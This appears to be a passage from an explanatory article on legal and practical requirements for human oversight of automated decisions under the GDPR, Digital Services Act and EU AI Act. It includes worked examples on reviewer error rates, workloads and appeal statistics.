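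Under both laws, the right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. If an organisation proves that a person was meaningfully involved in the initial decision, a refused applicant has no right to a second review under these provisions. The applicant may then have to rely on other laws or on the organisation's own appeals procedure.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows the first decision to be fully automatic. If an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. "Supervision" is somewhat open to interpretation, since an employee who approves a hundred software-drafted replies at once is arguably supervising them without properly reviewing each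 complaint.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people obtain an explanation of a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle them to a new decision by a human. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right to explanation may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

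### The duty to oversee

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override any output and stop the system safely.

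According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Neither article specifies how many cases one person may handle or what share of errors they must catch.

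The most specific requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm any match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before the deployer acts on it. In an experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers working with a strict threshold accepted 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones. At those rates, two reviewers who judged independently would both accept only 4% of false matches, but also only 45% of true ones. Trained officers may do better than the people in that experiment. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum.

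These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act apply in the meantime.

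### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against rules that require human oversight. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. He argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. The policies nevertheless reassure officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms they might otherwise have considered too unreliable or controversial. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

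Suppose an agency will accept wrong decisions in at most 4% of cases, and a vendor offers a classifier that is wrong in 10%. The agency would reject the classifier without human review, but it expects reviewers to catch 70% of the errors without overriding any correct answers. That would leave 3% of decisions wrong, so the agency buys the classifier. In practice, the reviewers catch 30% of the errors and override 3% of the correct answers. Of 1,000 decisions, 70 errors remain and the reviewers add 27, so 9.7% are wrong.

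The argument depends on two claims. The first is that people can't do what the rules assume. The evidence on missed errors supports this for many tasks but not all. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, seem to have coped reasonably well with faulty scores. The second is that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. This is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns what an agency would have done under a different law.

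Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the proposal and approve or reject it. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human reviewers.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but accept much of the criticism. They warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if people have responsibility but no means of preventing harm, and that individual overseers can become scapegoats. They would still keep human oversight as one safety layer among several, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In their template, an organisation records who watches the system, what information they receive, when they should intervene and what they can do.

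Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises suggest the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but they don't test whether oversight planned this way reduces harm.

Gaube and colleagues ask for evidence, as Green does, but the two positions differ on what should happen if there isn't any. Green would not let the agency adopt the algorithm, whereas Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. They also acknowledge that turning the legal requirements into testable criteria is difficult. Green's answer seems better for a new system with serious consequences, because an organisation that already depends on a classifier will find it hard to give up.

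Many organisations may be far from either standard. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams preparing for Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. A chart can show who holds the job, but not whether that person has ever caught an error. Much better evidence would be how often reviewers catch planted errors and how often they override correct answers.

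### Authority to override without penalty

Reviewers who can override an AI may still have good reasons not to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. Suppose a reviewer has to complete 40 cases an hour, and it takes 30 seconds to accept an answer but five minutes to override one and explain why. If 10 of the 40 answers need overriding, a reviewer who does the job properly will take 65 minutes and miss the target. The organisation could leave overrides out of the target. Paying a bonus for each override would be a mistake, because it would encourage false ones.

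Some of the pressure comes from reviewers themselves. Faas and colleagues describe the 2025 workshops, in which twelve people oversaw automatic grading. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed the most efficient way to find errors, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a more positive experience. Reviewers with these feelings would correct harsh grades more readily than generous ones. An organisation can check for this by planting some grades that are too harsh and others that are too generous.

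People also need to know who is responsible for a missed error. One workshop group felt that somebody had to be responsible for a grade and that it couldn't be the AI. A participant in another group felt safer sharing responsibility with the system. If nobody decides this, some reviewers will regrade everything to protect themselves, while others will assume that the software has already caught any errors.

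Correcting individual answers is often not enough. In one example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can correct the AI's report on a patient, but only a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for particular conditions. A reviewer who sees the same mistake every day needs to know how to reach someone who can restrict or suspend the AI.

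### Competence and a shared standard

Reviewers can know the subject and still not know what the system is supposed to do. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and each tutor read at least five of the conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors' task was much like reviewing a classifier's outputs, although the assistant was not a classifier, because they judged a large number of outputs one at a time.

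The tutors knew statistics but had no agreed standard for a good answer, such as how much of a hint the assistant could give before it was doing the student's homework. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors also contradicted each other and asked for common guidance. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can make such disagreements visible but can't resolve them, because someone responsible for the system has to decide what it should do.

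When a classifier's categories have unclear boundaries, reviewers may disagree about the correct label. For example, two reviewers may disagree about whether a newsletter is spam if the recipient signed up years ago and no longer wants it, and each may count the other's decision as an error. Before measuring how many errors reviewers catch, an organisation should have several of them label the same cases independently, look at where they disagree, and write rules for those cases.

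Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the skill they need to oversee it. As a precaution, an organisation can have reviewers decide a small share of cases without seeing the classifier's answer. This keeps reviewers in practice and lets the organisation measure how well they do on their own.

### Independent information and enough time

A loan officer who sees only the figures that went into the classifier can't tell if the applicant's income is wrong. The officer needs the payslip, or permission to call the applicant. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three problems: the relevant information isn't available, the reviewer doesn't notice it, or the reviewer misinterprets it. Training won't help if the payslip isn't in the file, and reviewers who have no time to open documents won't benefit from more of them.

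Reviewers need to treat information from the system with some caution. Several tutors in the field study valued the work for what they learned from it, and one learned from how the assistant responded to students. Faas and colleagues point out that this could make the tutors' judgement depend on the system they were supposed to assess. A new loan officer who learns the job from a classifier's explanations may likewise learn its systematic errors along with what it gets right.

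If a careful check takes three minutes, the 400 deferred cases in the earlier example require 20 hours of work, or almost three people working seven hours each. One person working seven hours would have only about one minute per case. The organisation would then have to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or accept that they will do little more than glance at each one.

When time is short, reviewers choose for themselves what to check, and their choices differ. In the grading workshops, some participants picked unusual answers, or answers with no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse on those. Others wanted to check students on the edge of failing, and one would have started where the AI was least confident. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to grade. Most of these choices are defensible, but each finds different errors, so the organisation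 should set the priority.

Two of the four groups also designed an interface without an accept-or-reject choice for each answer, to keep people from regrading everything. This might save time, but without a mark on each accepted answer, nobody can tell later which ones a person checked.

The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They liked a new filter that let them choose which conversations to read. If people reviewing a classifier's decisions could choose cases this way, they would also need to review a fixed or random set, because otherwise they might never review the dull ones.

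### From overrides to a better classifier

A useful record contains the classifier's answer and score, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it, the time spent, and the correct answer if it later becomes known. It has to cover accepted answers as well as overrides, because a hundred overrides in a month could be 50% of 200 reviews or 0.5% of 20,000.

The AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but these logs don't necessarily include a reviewer's reasons. Six months may also be too short. If a borrower defaults two years after the bank approved the loan, the bank may already have deleted the record that would show whether the reviewer or the classifier was right.

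In the field study, the tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes. Tutors said they didn't know whether their work helped. In week nine, the researchers turned recurring comments into new instructions for the assistant to keep explanations short and give less away in its hints. They added several interface features at the same time.

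Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, roughly the feeling that they could do the job well. But they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, and they wanted the assistant to change more often. With eight people, about three weeks of use and several changes at once, the study can't show which change raised the ratings. It suggests that a single update is not enough to convince people that anyone uses their corrections.

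For example, a reviewer at a bank might override a classifier's "likely to default" result for 30 seasonal workers in a month and report the pattern. An analyst would then check a random sample of seasonal workers' applications, including some whose results nobody changed, and might find that the classifier treats months without wages as missed payments. The bank would send all seasonal workers' applications to a person while the developers correct the data and retrain the model. The developers would test the new version on cases they kept out of training, and someone would tell the reviewer what changed.

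The analyst's check is essential because reviewers can share a mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, most participants made the same mistake about purchased electricity, and retraining a model on their corrections would have taught it that mistake.

### What appeals can and cannot measure

Appeals are another source of corrections, and the Digital Services Act makes them partly visible by requiring platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The reversal rate, the share of complaints that succeed, doesn't measure the classifier's errors, as the example of an invented platform shows.

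The platform's classifier removes one million posts in six months, 50,000 of them by mistake. Of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, 30% complain. In the first column of the table, 2% of users whose posts were rightly removed also complain, and reviewers restore 80% of the wrongly removed posts they see and 5% of the rightly removed ones. The second column changes only the 2% complaint rate, which rises to 6%, perhaps because the platform has made its form easier to find. The third column returns to 2% but has careless reviewers, who restore only 40% of the wrongly removed posts they see.

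| | Starting point | More unfounded complaints | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Complaints | 34,000 | 72,000 | 34,000 |
| Removals reversed | 12,950 | 14,850 | 6,950 |
| Reversal rate | 38% | 21% | 20% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Wrong removals still in place | 38,000 | 38,000 | 44,000 |

The classifier is wrong in 5% of its removals throughout, and none of the published rates is close to that figure. The 38% reversal rate greatly overstates the error rate because people with a good case complain more often, while dividing reversals by all removals understates it because most of those affected never complain. If the reversal rate drops from 38% to about 20%, it could be because more people with weak cases are complaining or because reviewers have stopped reading properly, and it's impossible to tell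 which from the rate alone.

Reversals are still useful, partly because they prove that the appeals process can change an outcome. If a platform never reversed a decision despite a known error rate, its appeals process would not be working. If complaints about one kind of post suddenly succeed much more often, the platform has good reason to examine how its classifier handles such posts, though the rise may have an innocent explanation, such as a change in the platform's rules.

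The platform needs a random audit to find the error rate, just as it does for a classifier's confident answers. If careful auditors found 50 mistakes among 1,000 removals, the true rate would probably be between 3.6% and 6.4%. They could also restore those 50 posts, about 35 of which would belong to people who had never complained.
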